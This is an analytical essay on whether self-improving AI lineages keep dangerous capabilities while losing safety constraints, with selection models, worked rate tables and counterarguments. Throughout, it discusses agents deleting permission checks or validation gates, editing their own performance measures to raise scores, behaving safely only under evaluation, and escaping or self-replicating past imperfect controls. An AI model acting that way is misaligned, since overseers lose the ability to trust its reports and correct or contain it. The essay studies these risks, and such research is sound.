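# Capability ratchets in self-improving systems: do dangerous capabilities persist while safety constraints are lost?

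## What the ratchet claim says and which systems it concerns

A capability ratchet is a pattern that some AI safety researchers expect in AI systems that change themselves over many rounds. In this pattern, a system almost never loses abilities it has gained, but it tends to lose the rules and checks, which take resources to run, that keep it from harmful actions. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn in only one direction.

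The term appears in Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a security analysis of agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks in many steps. They write that capabilities, which include tools, stored knowledge and permissions, are "almost never voluntarily relinquished" because self-improvement favours only more capable versions. A dangerous capability is one that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computers. They argue that once a system acquires such a capability, it keeps it permanently and may combine it with others it acquires later.

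This argument is based on how selection works, and measurement is needed to find out how often real systems lose an ability. Lin and colleagues don't give a number for "almost never", and in their summary table they make the stronger claim that capabilities "only increase".

### The improvement loop and its three stores

A self-improving system is an AI system, or a process that builds AI systems, whose lasting changes to itself shape its later changes. In each round, called a generation, the system proposes changes, evaluates them and keeps some. A lineage is the chain of versions from the first one (the founder) to the current one. The fitness signal is the measurement used to decide which versions survive, such as a benchmark score or another model's verdict on the work. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), recursive self-improvement is distinctive because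 the modified system takes part in the next cycle. A chatbot that drafts an answer, criticises it and writes a better one has improved the answer, but it starts the next conversation unchanged.

Lin and colleagues use three conditions to decide which systems count. A fitness signal must steer the changes, the changes must outlast the session, and the system must decide when and what to change without a person approving each step. An agent that saves every conversation doesn't qualify, because no fitness signal steers what it keeps. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human feedback, doesn't qualify either, because people controlled the tuning. Voyager, an agent that writes small programs and reuses them later, meets all three conditions.

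*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of self-improvement methods, lists three places where a system can store its changes: model parameters, memory and skills, and agent code.

- **Model weights** are the numbers inside the neural network that training sets. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe a loop in which the model gathers or generates training data, picks out the useful part and trains on it, while automated evaluation guides the cycle. The result is spread over a great many numbers, so nobody can point to the ones that hold a given skill and delete them.
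- **Memory and tools** are notes, instructions and small programs that the agent writes for its own later use. A person can read them and strike out a line.
- **The agent's own program code** surrounds the model and determines which steps it takes, which tools it may call and which permission checks it must pass. A check that sits in this code is one more thing the loop can edit.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call everything outside the model its scaffold and note that scaffold changes are faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to the model. Lin and colleagues agree that nobody can precisely undo a weight update. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights brings back the old version but loses everything the model has learned since.

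A trait can also move from one store to another. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. If the agent uses the trick only once, the failure ends there. But if it saves the trick as a reusable skill, scores well with it and uses it again, and someone then trains a model on the resulting work, the shortcut may enter the model's weights, and deleting the skill file would no longer remove it.

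In a wider loop, a laboratory uses one model to help build the next. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that capable machines could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure can form this loop together, without one program having to rewrite its own code. Anthropic, in an essay summarised in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), describes a continuum from people writing all the code, through coding assistants and agents that delegate to other agents, to agents that design and train their successors. A new model in this loop may start from fresh weights, in which case it inherits through training data, code and methods. Such inheritance can be hard to see. Gong and colleagues point to experiments in which a trait passed between models through generated data that did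 not visibly contain it.

The laboratory loop does not meet Lin and colleagues' autonomy condition as long as people approve the steps. Applying the ratchet claim to laboratories therefore goes beyond what they claim, and whether that broader claim is true depends on what people choose to keep.

### Variation, inheritance, selection and drift

The vocabulary of the claim is evolutionary, and four words carry most of it. Variation is the supply of differences between versions, which the proposing step provides. Inheritance is the passing of a version's traits to its successors. Selection is change that occurs because some versions survive or multiply more than others on account of their traits. Drift is change that occurs by chance or copying error, without any advantage to the changed version. (Biologists usually file copying errors under mutation and reserve drift for luck in who reproduces.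 For a lineage of programs the two come to much the same thing.)

An agent can lose a safety constraint through selection. For example, if it must write a log entry before every action, a new version that skips the log might be chosen because it finishes more tasks in the time allowed. An agent can also lose a constraint through drift. It might shorten its own instructions to save space and drop the line that forbids it to send files to outsiders. If the test tasks never involve outsiders, the score stays the same and the shorter version is kept.

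Chance matters most when the population is small. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, treats random effects with the Wright-Fisher model, in which the population size is fixed and each new member copies a randomly picked member of the previous generation. In a large population, a rare accident usually disappears. Many self-improving agents have a population of one, the current version, so a single accident that gets through the evaluation immediately affects the whole lineage.

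The parallel with biology is imperfect because genetic mutations arise without regard to what would help the organism, whereas an agent proposes changes with a goal in view. This matters for the ratchet because the agent's proposals may already favor adding abilities, or removing whatever slows it down, before any evaluation.

### Two claims under one name

Lin and colleagues use the term capability ratchet only for the persistence of capabilities. They discuss the loss of safeguards under other names and attach conditions to it. A safeguard is any rule, check, limit or trained disposition that keeps a system from harmful actions. They argue that evaluation rewards capability over safety "whenever safety is not explicitly encoded in the fitness function". A safety check becomes a target when it is in the part of the system that the loop can rewrite. A developer who scores safety, or puts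 the check out of the loop's reach, weakens the argument that safeguards are lost but not the argument that capabilities persist.

Either half of the claim can be true without the other. An agent might keep every technique it learned for finding flaws in software while a permission check on a separate machine, which the agent cannot edit, still blocks attacks. In the opposite case, long training on a narrow task weakens both a model's refusals and its older skills. Gong and colleagues warn against inferring one half from the other, because a system that forgets a capability has not necessarily become less safe, and a model can gain capability from further training while its refusals grow less reliable. They want evaluators to measure capability and safety separately.

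The same separation applies to a single model at a single moment. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned (departing from what its developers and users intend), for example by obediently helping a malicious user. A misaligned model may also be too weak to do much damage. The ratchet claim warns of a version that has the dangerous capability and lacks the safeguard, so both conditions must hold in the same lineage.

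### A ratchet as a pair of rates

"Almost never" is a statement about a rate, so it is worth writing the rates down. Take one trait, which may be a capability or a safeguard. Let *g* be the probability that a lineage without the trait gains it in one generation, and *l* the probability that a lineage with the trait loses it. If a share *p* of many such lineages has the trait now, the share one generation later is

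*p*′ = *p*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *p*)*g*

The share stops changing when *p*′ equals *p*, which is when *p* = *g*/(*g* + *l*). A population genetics lecture from the University of Washington derives the same formula for a gene that mutation sometimes breaks and sometimes repairs. In its example, the break rate is 1 in 10 million and the repair rate is 2 in 100 million, so mutation by itself pushes the gene toward loss and leaves it working in only one sixth of cases.

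The formula gives these values for a few pairs of rates. A lineage that has the trait keeps it for an average time of 1/*l*.

| Chance of gain per generation (*g*) | Chance of loss per generation (*l*) | Long-run share with the trait | Average generations before loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 98% | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 2% | 20 |

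When the gain rate *g* is 0.05, the trait is present half the time if the loss rate *l* is also 0.05, and nearly always if *l* is 0.001. When both rates are 0.001, the trait is again present half the time, but a lineage that gains the capability still keeps it for a thousand generations on average. The claim that capabilities persist is therefore a claim about how small *l* is. The claim about safeguards is that their loss rate is well above the rate at which anything restores them, as in the last line of the table.

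A ratchet is a process in which change in one direction is much more likely than its reversal. This definition allows exceptions, so one agent losing one skill would not refute the claim that a process is a ratchet. Biologists take a similar approach to Dollo's law, which holds that a complex structure, once lost in evolution, does not return. They fit one model that forbids reversals and another that permits them, then compare how well each explains the family tree, as *Challenging and redefining Dollo’s law of evolution* describes.

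A lineage loses a trait when a proposed change would remove it and the loop keeps that change, so *l* is the probability that a proposal would remove the trait multiplied by the probability that the loop keeps such a proposal. If 5% of proposals would break a certain skill, and the evaluation tests that skill and rejects 98% of them, then *l* for the skill is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001. If another 5% would break a safeguard that no test covers, and the loop keeps them all, then *l* for the safeguard is 0.05. As this invented example shows, the asymmetry can arise merely from what the fitness signal measures, without any hostility to safety in the system. A test for the safeguard could close the gap.

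Lin and colleagues offer one calculation for the safety side. A 1% fall in safety compliance per generation, too small for most monitoring to detect, adds up to a 40% fall after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right (0.99 to the 50th power is about 0.605), but it assumes no repair. If each generation also restored 1% of the missing compliance, the fall after 50 generations would be 32%, and compliance would eventually level off at one half rather than continuing toward zero.

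Constant rates are a simplification. The Washington lecture says its own equilibrium "isn't real", because a gene that has stopped working keeps accumulating damage and becomes harder to repair. An unused skill in a self-improving system could decay in the same way. A skill that later changes depend on would instead become entrenched, with its loss rate *l* falling over time because removing it would break more and more.

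### Capabilities in use and capabilities in reserve

The value of *l* depends on what counts as losing a capability. A capability is active when the current version can use it without modification. It is recoverable when the current version does not show it but someone, or the system itself, could restore it with little effort. The weights may still hold the capability, so that a suitable prompt or brief training restores it. Some processes also keep an archive of past versions to select from again, and one of those versions may have the capability. The lineage has lost the capability altogether only when neither route works.

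Self-improving systems do lose active capabilities. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite an agent's workflow to improve its performance on complex airline, retail and telecom tasks, then retested the agent on the simple tasks it had started from. After unrestricted rewriting, the agent solved 41.8% of the simple tasks on average. When the rewriting model was told to preserve the behaviour behind earlier successes, the agent solved 52.8% and also did better on the complex tasks. They found similar erosion in skill libraries, memory and weights. In a skill library of limited size, for example, new entries for number theory pushed out older ones for geometry.

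For active capabilities, *l* is not zero, so the claim that capabilities "only increase" is false as a general rule. The sentence about voluntary relinquishment still holds if read literally, since the agent gave up nothing on purpose, even though the lineage lost skills by accident. But Yu and colleagues measured the performance of the evolved agent, and the starting workflow would still work for anyone who had saved it. The loss rate can therefore be high for active capabilities and very low for recoverable ones.

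*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between a version's past evaluations, its eligibility to run now and its role in generating the next changes. This distinction matters in systems that keep an archive of versions, because a version that the operators have barred from running may still serve as the parent of new ones, and its capabilities may reappear in them.

Weights also retain unused behaviours, but less visibly. In some studies reviewed by Gong and colleagues, a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present) survived later safety training. Similarly, a model may retain a dangerous capability that it no longer displays in tests.

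Only active capabilities matter for the harm the running system could do today. Recoverable capabilities also matter if an attacker, a careless developer or a later generation might revive them. The same distinction applies to safeguards. An archive that preserves a dangerous skill from generation 10 also preserves the permission check removed in generation 30, so anyone who notices the check is missing could restore it.

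## The case for the ratchet: why selection would keep capabilities and drop costly safeguards

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI development meets the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Where these conditions hold, traits that help their carriers spread become more common, even without genes. Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents that deceive people, gain power and follow weak moral constraints.

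A self-improving system meets the conditions for selection almost by design, because its loop generates variants, builds on earlier versions and keeps only some of them. Hendrycks argues that even a model trained from scratch builds on earlier versions, since its developers reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before.

It follows by deduction that selection will change the mix of traits. Which traits win is a separate matter, and the Price equation, the general equation for selection that Hendrycks relies on, leaves it open. When offspring take exactly after their parents, the equation reads

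change in the average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

The covariance is positive if carriers of the trait tend to leave more successors and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The equation is true by definition for any population, so it can't be used to predict which sign a given trait will have. The ratchet claim assumes that the sign is positive for capabilities and negative for safeguards. Both are empirical assumptions about what particular loops measure.

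### Why a capability, once gained, would stay

Lin and colleagues argue there is "no natural selection pressure" for less capable versions. If the fitness signal measures only success at tasks, this almost follows logically, because no version can raise its score by getting worse at something the tasks require.

Few loops test a dangerous capability directly, but they can still preserve one because the same capability can serve many tasks. An agent that learns to trace how an unfamiliar program handles its input can use that skill to repair the program or to break into it. A loop that scores only repairs will still preserve most of the skills needed to break in.

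Some dangerous abilities may also directly help a system survive. Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one so closely tied into daily operations that switching it off would disrupt them. Operators are more likely to keep the second. He expects skill at deceiving people, acquiring resources and copying oneself to other computers to help a system survive too. This can happen even if the systems don't want to survive, as long as those with the trait stay in use longer.

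Inheritance is also more direct than in biology. An agent that works out a technique can save it as a tool, and every successor starts with that tool, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit his skill at the forge. Lin and colleagues call the agents' kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. A new technique reaches the next generation intact, without first spreading through a population.

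Tools also become more entrenched as the library grows. A library of 10 tools contains 45 possible pairs, and a library of 100 contains 4,950. Most pairs will never matter, but each pair the agent comes to rely on is another reason to keep both tools.

This half of the case is weakest where it infers that a capability will persist because nothing selects against it. Such a capability can still be lost through drift. If no test covers a skill, the loop will keep a version that has lost it as readily as one that still has it. Idle capabilities are also a burden, since each stored tool makes the right one harder to find and takes up space that newer entries may need, as in the skill libraries that Yu and colleagues studied. The argument for persistence therefore assumes that a dangerous capability is either used regularly or shares most of its parts with capabilities that are.

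### Why a costly safeguard would go

Safety overhead is the score, time, money or completed work lost by using a safeguard. To argue about this overhead, Hendrycks compares a company that tells its agent "don't break the law" with a less responsible one that tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". He expects the second agent to do better in general because it has more options. It may seldom break the law, but it can do so when that would give it an advantage.

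An agent that can violate a safety constraint has every plan open to an otherwise identical agent that must obey it, so its best available plan scores at least as high. How often it scores higher is an empirical question. The agent has to encounter situations in which a violation raises its score, recognise them, and avoid penalties that cancel the gain. An agent that misjudges its chance of getting caught can do worse with more options than with fewer.

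Hendrycks also describes a slower route, in which people remove the safeguard themselves. Overseers check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months or years without having to correct it, the company drops the checks for efficiency.

Selection could drop even a worthwhile safeguard if the accidents it prevents are rare. Suppose a check adds 1% to the work of each run and prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in 10,000 runs and waste as much work as 1,000 runs. On average, the check saves ten times as much work as it adds. But about 95% of 500-run tests will contain no accident, and in those tests the version without the check will look about 1% more efficient.

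Lin and colleagues make the same argument about automated evaluation. They cite the safety tax, the finding that safety training measurably reduces a model's reasoning performance, and conclude that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". They expect this to weaken the model's trained dispositions, remove safety tools from its library and strip filters from its code. They call the tendency "an intrinsic property of optimization itself", which is too broad, because they limit the effect to loops whose fitness signal omits safety.

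Selection among simulated replicators can remove burdensome traits, but it can also favor them. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) started with a hand-designed program that copies other programs and occasionally makes a mistake. Short parasites appeared almost immediately and spread because shorter programs take less time to copy. The replicators then became shorter too. Both changes fit Lin and colleagues' prediction that burdensome traits are lost. But the replicators also evolved a mechanism that slowed copying, which narrowed the difference in copying speed. A trait that slows its carrier can spread if it also protects the carrier from something worse. Whether a safeguard's covariance with fitness is negative therefore depends on the dangers in the environment where selection takes place.

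Hendrycks also finds evidence in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was more versatile and much harder to understand. He argues that competition for performance led developers to give up transparency, modular design and mathematical guarantees one after another. But no developer removed a safeguard to save its overhead. Developers adopted deep learning because it performed better, and it happened to be opaque. Safety properties can therefore disappear as a by-product of progress, which is a different mechanism from selection against safeguards because of their overhead.

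### How fast selection removes a safeguard

The speed of the loss can be calculated once the cost is known. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, gives a general rule for populations of AI agents that produce successors: multiply each type's share by its expected number of offspring, allocate those offspring to the types they belong to, and divide by the total. Take the simplest case, with only two types and offspring that always match their parents. Let *p* be the share of the population that carries a safeguard, and suppose carriers leave (1 − *c*) successors for every one that non-carriers leave. The share in the next generation is

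*p*′ = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the number of carriers for each non-carrier. Dividing the carriers' share by the non-carriers' share removes the denominator and leaves

odds′ = (1 − *c*) × odds

Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 − *c*. A share of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and a share of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so falling from 99% to 50% takes ln 99 / −ln(1 − *c*) generations.

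| Fitness cost of the safeguard (*c*) | Generations to fall from 99% to 50% | Generations to fall from 99% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 457 | about 914 |
| 5% | about 90 | about 179 |
| 10% | about 44 | about 87 |

A safeguard that lowers fitness by 1% would take 457 generations to fall to half of the population. That is about 15 months at one generation a day, or 19 days at one an hour. Most of the decline comes late: halfway through, 91% of the population still has the safeguard, and anyone who tracked only that share would see little cause for concern.

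All of this follows from the assumptions, but they may not hold in practice. The cost *c* has to stay the same for hundreds of generations. It must also measure the reduction in successors, which may differ from the reduction in score. A version that scores 5% lower might leave 5% fewer successors, or no successors at all. The sign of *c* matters even more, because if a safeguard raised its carriers' fitness, it would spread through the population at the same speed under the same formula.

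Under the odds rule, selection alone can't remove a safeguard that every member of the population has, however much it lowers fitness. Cadotte's general rule separates selection, which weights parents by their number of offspring, from transmission, which determines how offspring differ from their parents. Transmission produces the first versions without the safeguard. Suppose 1 in 1,000 offspring of parents with the safeguard lose it by accident, and none regain it. Without selection, the share with the safeguard would take about 693 generations to fall from 100% to 50%. If the safeguard also lowers fitness by 5%, the same fall takes about 77 generations.

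### When the loop keeps the better of two versions

The odds rule describes a large population in which versions leave successors in proportion to their fitness. Many self-improving agents instead have one current version, generate one alternative, test both and keep the higher scorer. A small difference between the two can then determine which one is kept, but only if the test can detect it.

Suppose the current version, which has a safeguard, and an alternative without it each attempt 500 tasks. Their long-run pass rates are 49% and 50%, so the expected gap is 5 tasks. If the runs are independent, chance gives that gap a standard deviation of about 16 tasks, roughly three times its expected size. The version with the safeguard scores lower in about 62% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a loss. The table gives the same calculation for other test sizes and gaps, with the version without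 the safeguard always at 50%.

| Number of tasks | Loses with a 1-point gap | Loses with a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 69% |
| 500 | 62% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 84% | over 99.9% |

A more precise test is therefore more likely to select against a safeguard that lowers the score, provided the test gives no credit for safety. With 50 tasks, a one-point drop hardly matters because the result is close to chance. If both versions attempt the same tasks and their results differ on only 5% of them, much of the noise cancels out. The version with the safeguard then loses about 84% of comparisons on 500 tasks, up from 62% when the two versions' results are independent.

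The long-run outcome also depends on how often the agent proposes removing or restoring the safeguard. If it proposes both equally often, the 62% figure implies that 38% of lineages will have the safeguard in the long run, compared with 50% if selection did not favor removing it. If the agent proposes restoring the safeguard only a tenth as often as removing it, the long-run share falls to about 6%, compared with 9% if selection did not favor removal.

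In this example, the rarity of repair contributes more to the loss of safeguards than their overhead does. That may well be realistic, since an agent can easily delete a line that checks permissions but must know what the line should protect to write one that works. However, the one-in-ten ratio is invented, and only observation of real systems can establish how often agents propose to restore a safeguard.

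### What a steady 1% loss assumes

In Lin and colleagues' example of decay, safety compliance falls by 1% per generation, leaving about 60% after 50 generations. This decline is hard to produce by selection alone. If compliance is the share of a population that carries a safeguard, and that share is 99%, a safeguard that lowers its carriers' fitness by 1% reduces the share by only about a hundredth of a percentage point in one generation. For selection alone to remove 1% of the compliance at that stage, the safeguard would have to halve its carriers' fitness. With a 1% reduction in fitness, the share would still be 98.4% after 50 generations.

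The example fits faulty transmission much better. If 1% of the offspring of carriers lose the safeguard and none regain it, compliance is multiplied by 0.99 each generation, as in the example's calculation. Copying and editing errors cause this decline, which would occur even if the safeguard put its carriers at no disadvantage.

The total loss also depends on how consistently compliance changes in one direction. Suppose compliance in a single lineage is equally likely to rise or fall by 1% in each generation. After 50 generations, it will typically be within about 7% of where it started. A 40% fall would require 50 falls in a row, which has a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. If the loop that prefers the less safe version in 62% of comparisons chooses each time between a version with 1% less compliance and one with 1% more, compliance falls by about 12% over 50 generations.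 For the loss to approach 40%, selection has to favor the less safe version in nearly every comparison, and nothing can restore the lost compliance.

The decline could also be worse than a steady 1%. Lin and colleagues cite work on an "alignment tipping process", in which a system deteriorates slowly until it reaches a threshold and then collapses. If such thresholds are common, assuming a constant rate would understate the danger. Lin and colleagues' practical point holds whether or not the rate is constant. At a steady 1%, a monitor that compares each version only with its immediate predecessor would detect a change of 1% and miss the gap of nearly 10% between the tenth version and the founder.

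### Safeguards that the system can edit

The argument so far has assumed that a safeguard disappears only when a proposal happens to drop it. A safeguard is more likely to be lost if it is among the things the agent is trying to improve. In some of the agents that Lin and colleagues analyse, part of the update procedure is inside the system it updates, so the agent can rewrite the procedure it uses to rewrite itself.

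Lin and colleagues call the result optimizer-optimizee collapse, meaning that the system carrying out the optimisation is also the system being optimised. The agent can then try to improve a permission check in its own code as it would any slow function. If removing the check saves time and the fitness signal rewards speed, the version without it scores higher. This can happen without a malfunction, and without the agent understanding what the check was for. Lin and colleagues consider it a "direct consequence" of putting the check within reach of the optimisation.

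If the agent can remove a safeguard, removing it raises the score, and the loop keeps whatever raises the score, then the system will lose the safeguard as soon as the agent proposes removing it. A developer can verify the first and third premises by reading the permissions and the code. The uncertain assumptions are that the safeguard lowers the score measurably and that the agent will find the edit that removes it. Better agents are more likely to find that edit, because a capable programmer looking for wasted time will soon notice a function that runs before every action.

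Losing a safeguard that controls which changes the system accepts also puts other safeguards at risk. One such safeguard is a validation gate, a test that a version must pass before it can run or be built on. If an edit removes the gate, every safeguard that the gate protected becomes more likely to be lost, and no remaining safety test would favour restoring the gate.

The argument applies to capabilities too. An agent may be able to edit the code that measures task performance as easily as the code that enforces permissions, and it can then raise its score by changing the measurement instead of doing better work. Selecting for a high score then no longer preserves the agent's skills, and they begin to drift as well. Lin and colleagues say this collapse amplifies all the other effects they list, including the capability ratchet. But when the agent edits the performance measure, the collapse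 should weaken the ratchet, because a loop that no longer measures ability cannot preserve it.

Their remedy is to keep critical constraints outside the part of the system that the loop can change, much as hardware prevents a program from writing to protected memory. This answers the argument about editing, but some versions could still get past a constraint without changing it.

### Imperfect containment and selection for escape

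A control that stops some versions and lets others through is itself a source of selection. Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that enable escape, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of an April 2026 PNAS paper by evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels. They compare this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics and pests becoming resistant to pesticides.

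The odds rule shows why selection should favor escape more strongly than any other trait. Suppose a control blocks a share *d* of all attempts by a version to leave successors, and a rare variant avoids the control completely. For every successor an ordinary version leaves, the variant leaves 1/(1 − *d*). A control that blocks 90% gives the variant a tenfold advantage, far more than any likely improvement in skill. If one version in a million starts with the trait, half the population has it after 6 generations. Reaching half takes about 20 generations if the control blocks 50% of attempts, and 3 if it blocks 99%.

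This argument is deductive, but it assumes that such a variant exists and that its successors inherit its way of escaping control. Stricter control lets an escaping variant take over faster, but it also leaves fewer survivors in which a new way of escaping could arise. Strict but imperfect control should therefore fail less often than looser control, but more quickly when it does.

A leaky control can still protect a safeguard for a time. Suppose versions with the safeguard leave 5% fewer successors, and a validation gate blocks 10% of the versions without it. The odds of carrying the safeguard are then multiplied by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, in each generation. The safeguard spreads as long as the percentage blocked is greater than the percentage of successors lost. But for versions that lack the safeguard and pass the gate anyway, *d* is zero, so they have the full 5% advantage over versions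 that are really safe.

Lin and colleagues call this process deceptive evolution. A version that behaves safely under evaluation and unsafely in service avoids the overhead of being safe, and it isn't removed for open misbehaviour. As evidence, they cite Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat on one kind of task then misbehaved more widely, including by pretending to accept their training. That research shows that training can make a model deceptive, but it doesn't show deception becoming more refined from one generation to the next, which is what the argument predicts.

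Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give a reason to expect AI to be harder to control than livestock, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and wool, which don't help an animal escape, and the animals became easier to control over thousands of years. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which also makes the systems better at deceiving people and evading controls. If that is right, selecting for capability also selects against control, which connects the two halves of the ratchet. This connection is an assumption, because a more able system might also be better at understanding and following its rules. We would need measurements to tell which effect is larger.

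In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that evaluators of complex systems can only observe behaviour, and that behaviour in tests is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs still has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test runs without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million runs without a failure, and each new version needs as many again.

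Escapes can also accumulate without any selection. Cadotte models an authorised population that occasionally produces unauthorised copies, which monitoring removes faster than they can replace themselves. In an example with 1,000 authorised agents, each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per generation of producing an escaped copy, and each escaped copy leaves half a successor on average. If the authorised population stays at 1,000, the number of escaped copies levels off at about 2. If it grows by 10% per generation, there are about 196 escaped copies after 50 generations, even though each escaped lineage is still dying out. Monitoring can therefore contain each individual escape without keeping the total down, and the remedy is to reduce the rate of new escapes.

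Cadotte also draws on biology to show that controls can grow stronger. In multicellular organisms, some cell lineages evolve ways around the limits on their growth, and new mechanisms to restrain them can evolve in response. The outcome depends on which side adapts faster, which the selection formula alone can't determine.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to present systems. The abstract of the PNAS paper, reproduced by The Living Library, predicts that cheating and deception will arise reliably in open environments, where no one decides which systems reproduce, as opposed to settings where people do. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution.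 Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between open and human-controlled settings but object that it lacks measurable thresholds. Without them, regulators cannot reproducibly determine when a deployed system has become able to evolve.

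## Two cases against the ratchet: people choose what survives, and a self-improver may protect its goals

People still decide which AI systems get copied, released and built upon. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), think this undermines the evolutionary argument for dangerous AI. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have used it to produce obedient animals.

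Another case against the ratchet is that an AI system able to rewrite itself has a reason to reject changes that would alter its goals. If those goals include a safeguard, the system itself would defend it through later rounds of improvement.

Both cases mainly challenge the claim that safeguards are lost. Breeders keep useful traits, and an agent with a goal keeps the skills that help it reach that goal, so neither case gives much reason to expect a lineage to lose its capabilities.

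### Degrees of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space", which has one dimension for each feature that makes a process more or less like textbook natural selection. One dimension is how faithfully parents pass on their traits. Another is how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck. A third is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in traits make only small differences to fitness.

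Many processes meet Lewontin's conditions only partly or in an odd way. Most computer viruses copy themselves, and some spread further than others, but the copies don't vary. Empires grow at different rates, but they have no clear moment of reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is also far from the textbook case. Developers borrow methods from competitors and older models, so lines of descent mix. They sometimes replace a whole design at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small variations. Above all, they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they choose what to keep with a purpose in mind. Boudry and Friederich think this purposeful choice of what survives matters most, because a breeder who decides which animals reproduce would still get more of the traits they want even if every variation were random.

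They conclude that natural selection "loses traction" when lineages tangle. But tangling could also strengthen the ratchet. A laboratory whose system loses a skill can copy the technique back from a competitor's published work, which raises the rate at which lineages regain capabilities. Laboratories can copy safeguards in the same way, but they will do so only if they want them.

### Why a breeder can favour docility

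The main objection to Hendrycks is that he uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that AI systems undergo selection. He then predicts selfish and power-seeking systems, as biologists expect from blind selection, where nobody chooses and whatever helps an organism reproduce becomes more common. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it does not affect whether the conditions hold. Boudry and Friederich reply that this difference strongly affects which traits spread.

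Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or prevent it from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. In the Price equation, this selection makes the covariance between docility and fitness positive. If developers discard AI systems that deceive their users, deception will lower a system's fitness in the same way.

Domestication in this sense means only that people control reproduction. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army may want AI systems that are good at killing, so a domesticated system can still be dangerous. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that a safeguard will last if the people doing the selecting want it and can tell which versions have it.

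People who select AI systems may not be able to tell which capabilities a system has kept. Engineers understand aircraft much better than they understand large neural networks, and Boudry and Friederich concede that this makes AI harder to control. They answer that breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years, yet their selection was not blind. This is right, but one of their own examples shows how selection can miss a danger. Domesticated potatoes have sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The plants had kept the capacity to make the poison, and growers who judged them by appearance and yield had no way of knowing. In the terms used for AI systems, the capability was inactive but recoverable.

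Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not push developers to select for the wrong things. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer while companies and countries competed. Airlines had strong reasons to prevent accidents because passengers, regulators and courts punished safety failures. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has far more uses than a reactor, which makes it harder to anticipate everything that could go wrong. The examples show that safety can improve under competition, but they can't show that AI developers face comparable penalties.

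### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in their April 2026 PNAS paper. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, in a "breeder" scenario people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in an "ecosystem" scenario selection arises from an open environment. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anyone rewarding them, although the programs never left their confined environment.

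The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors think techniques like this are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the programming tasks used as tests, so people still determine which agents reproduce.

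| Process | What produces new variants | What decides which variants persist |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Breeders' preferences |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model that rewrites agents | Mainly scores on coding tests that people chose |
| Openly released models | Users who retrain or combine models | The choices of many users and platforms |
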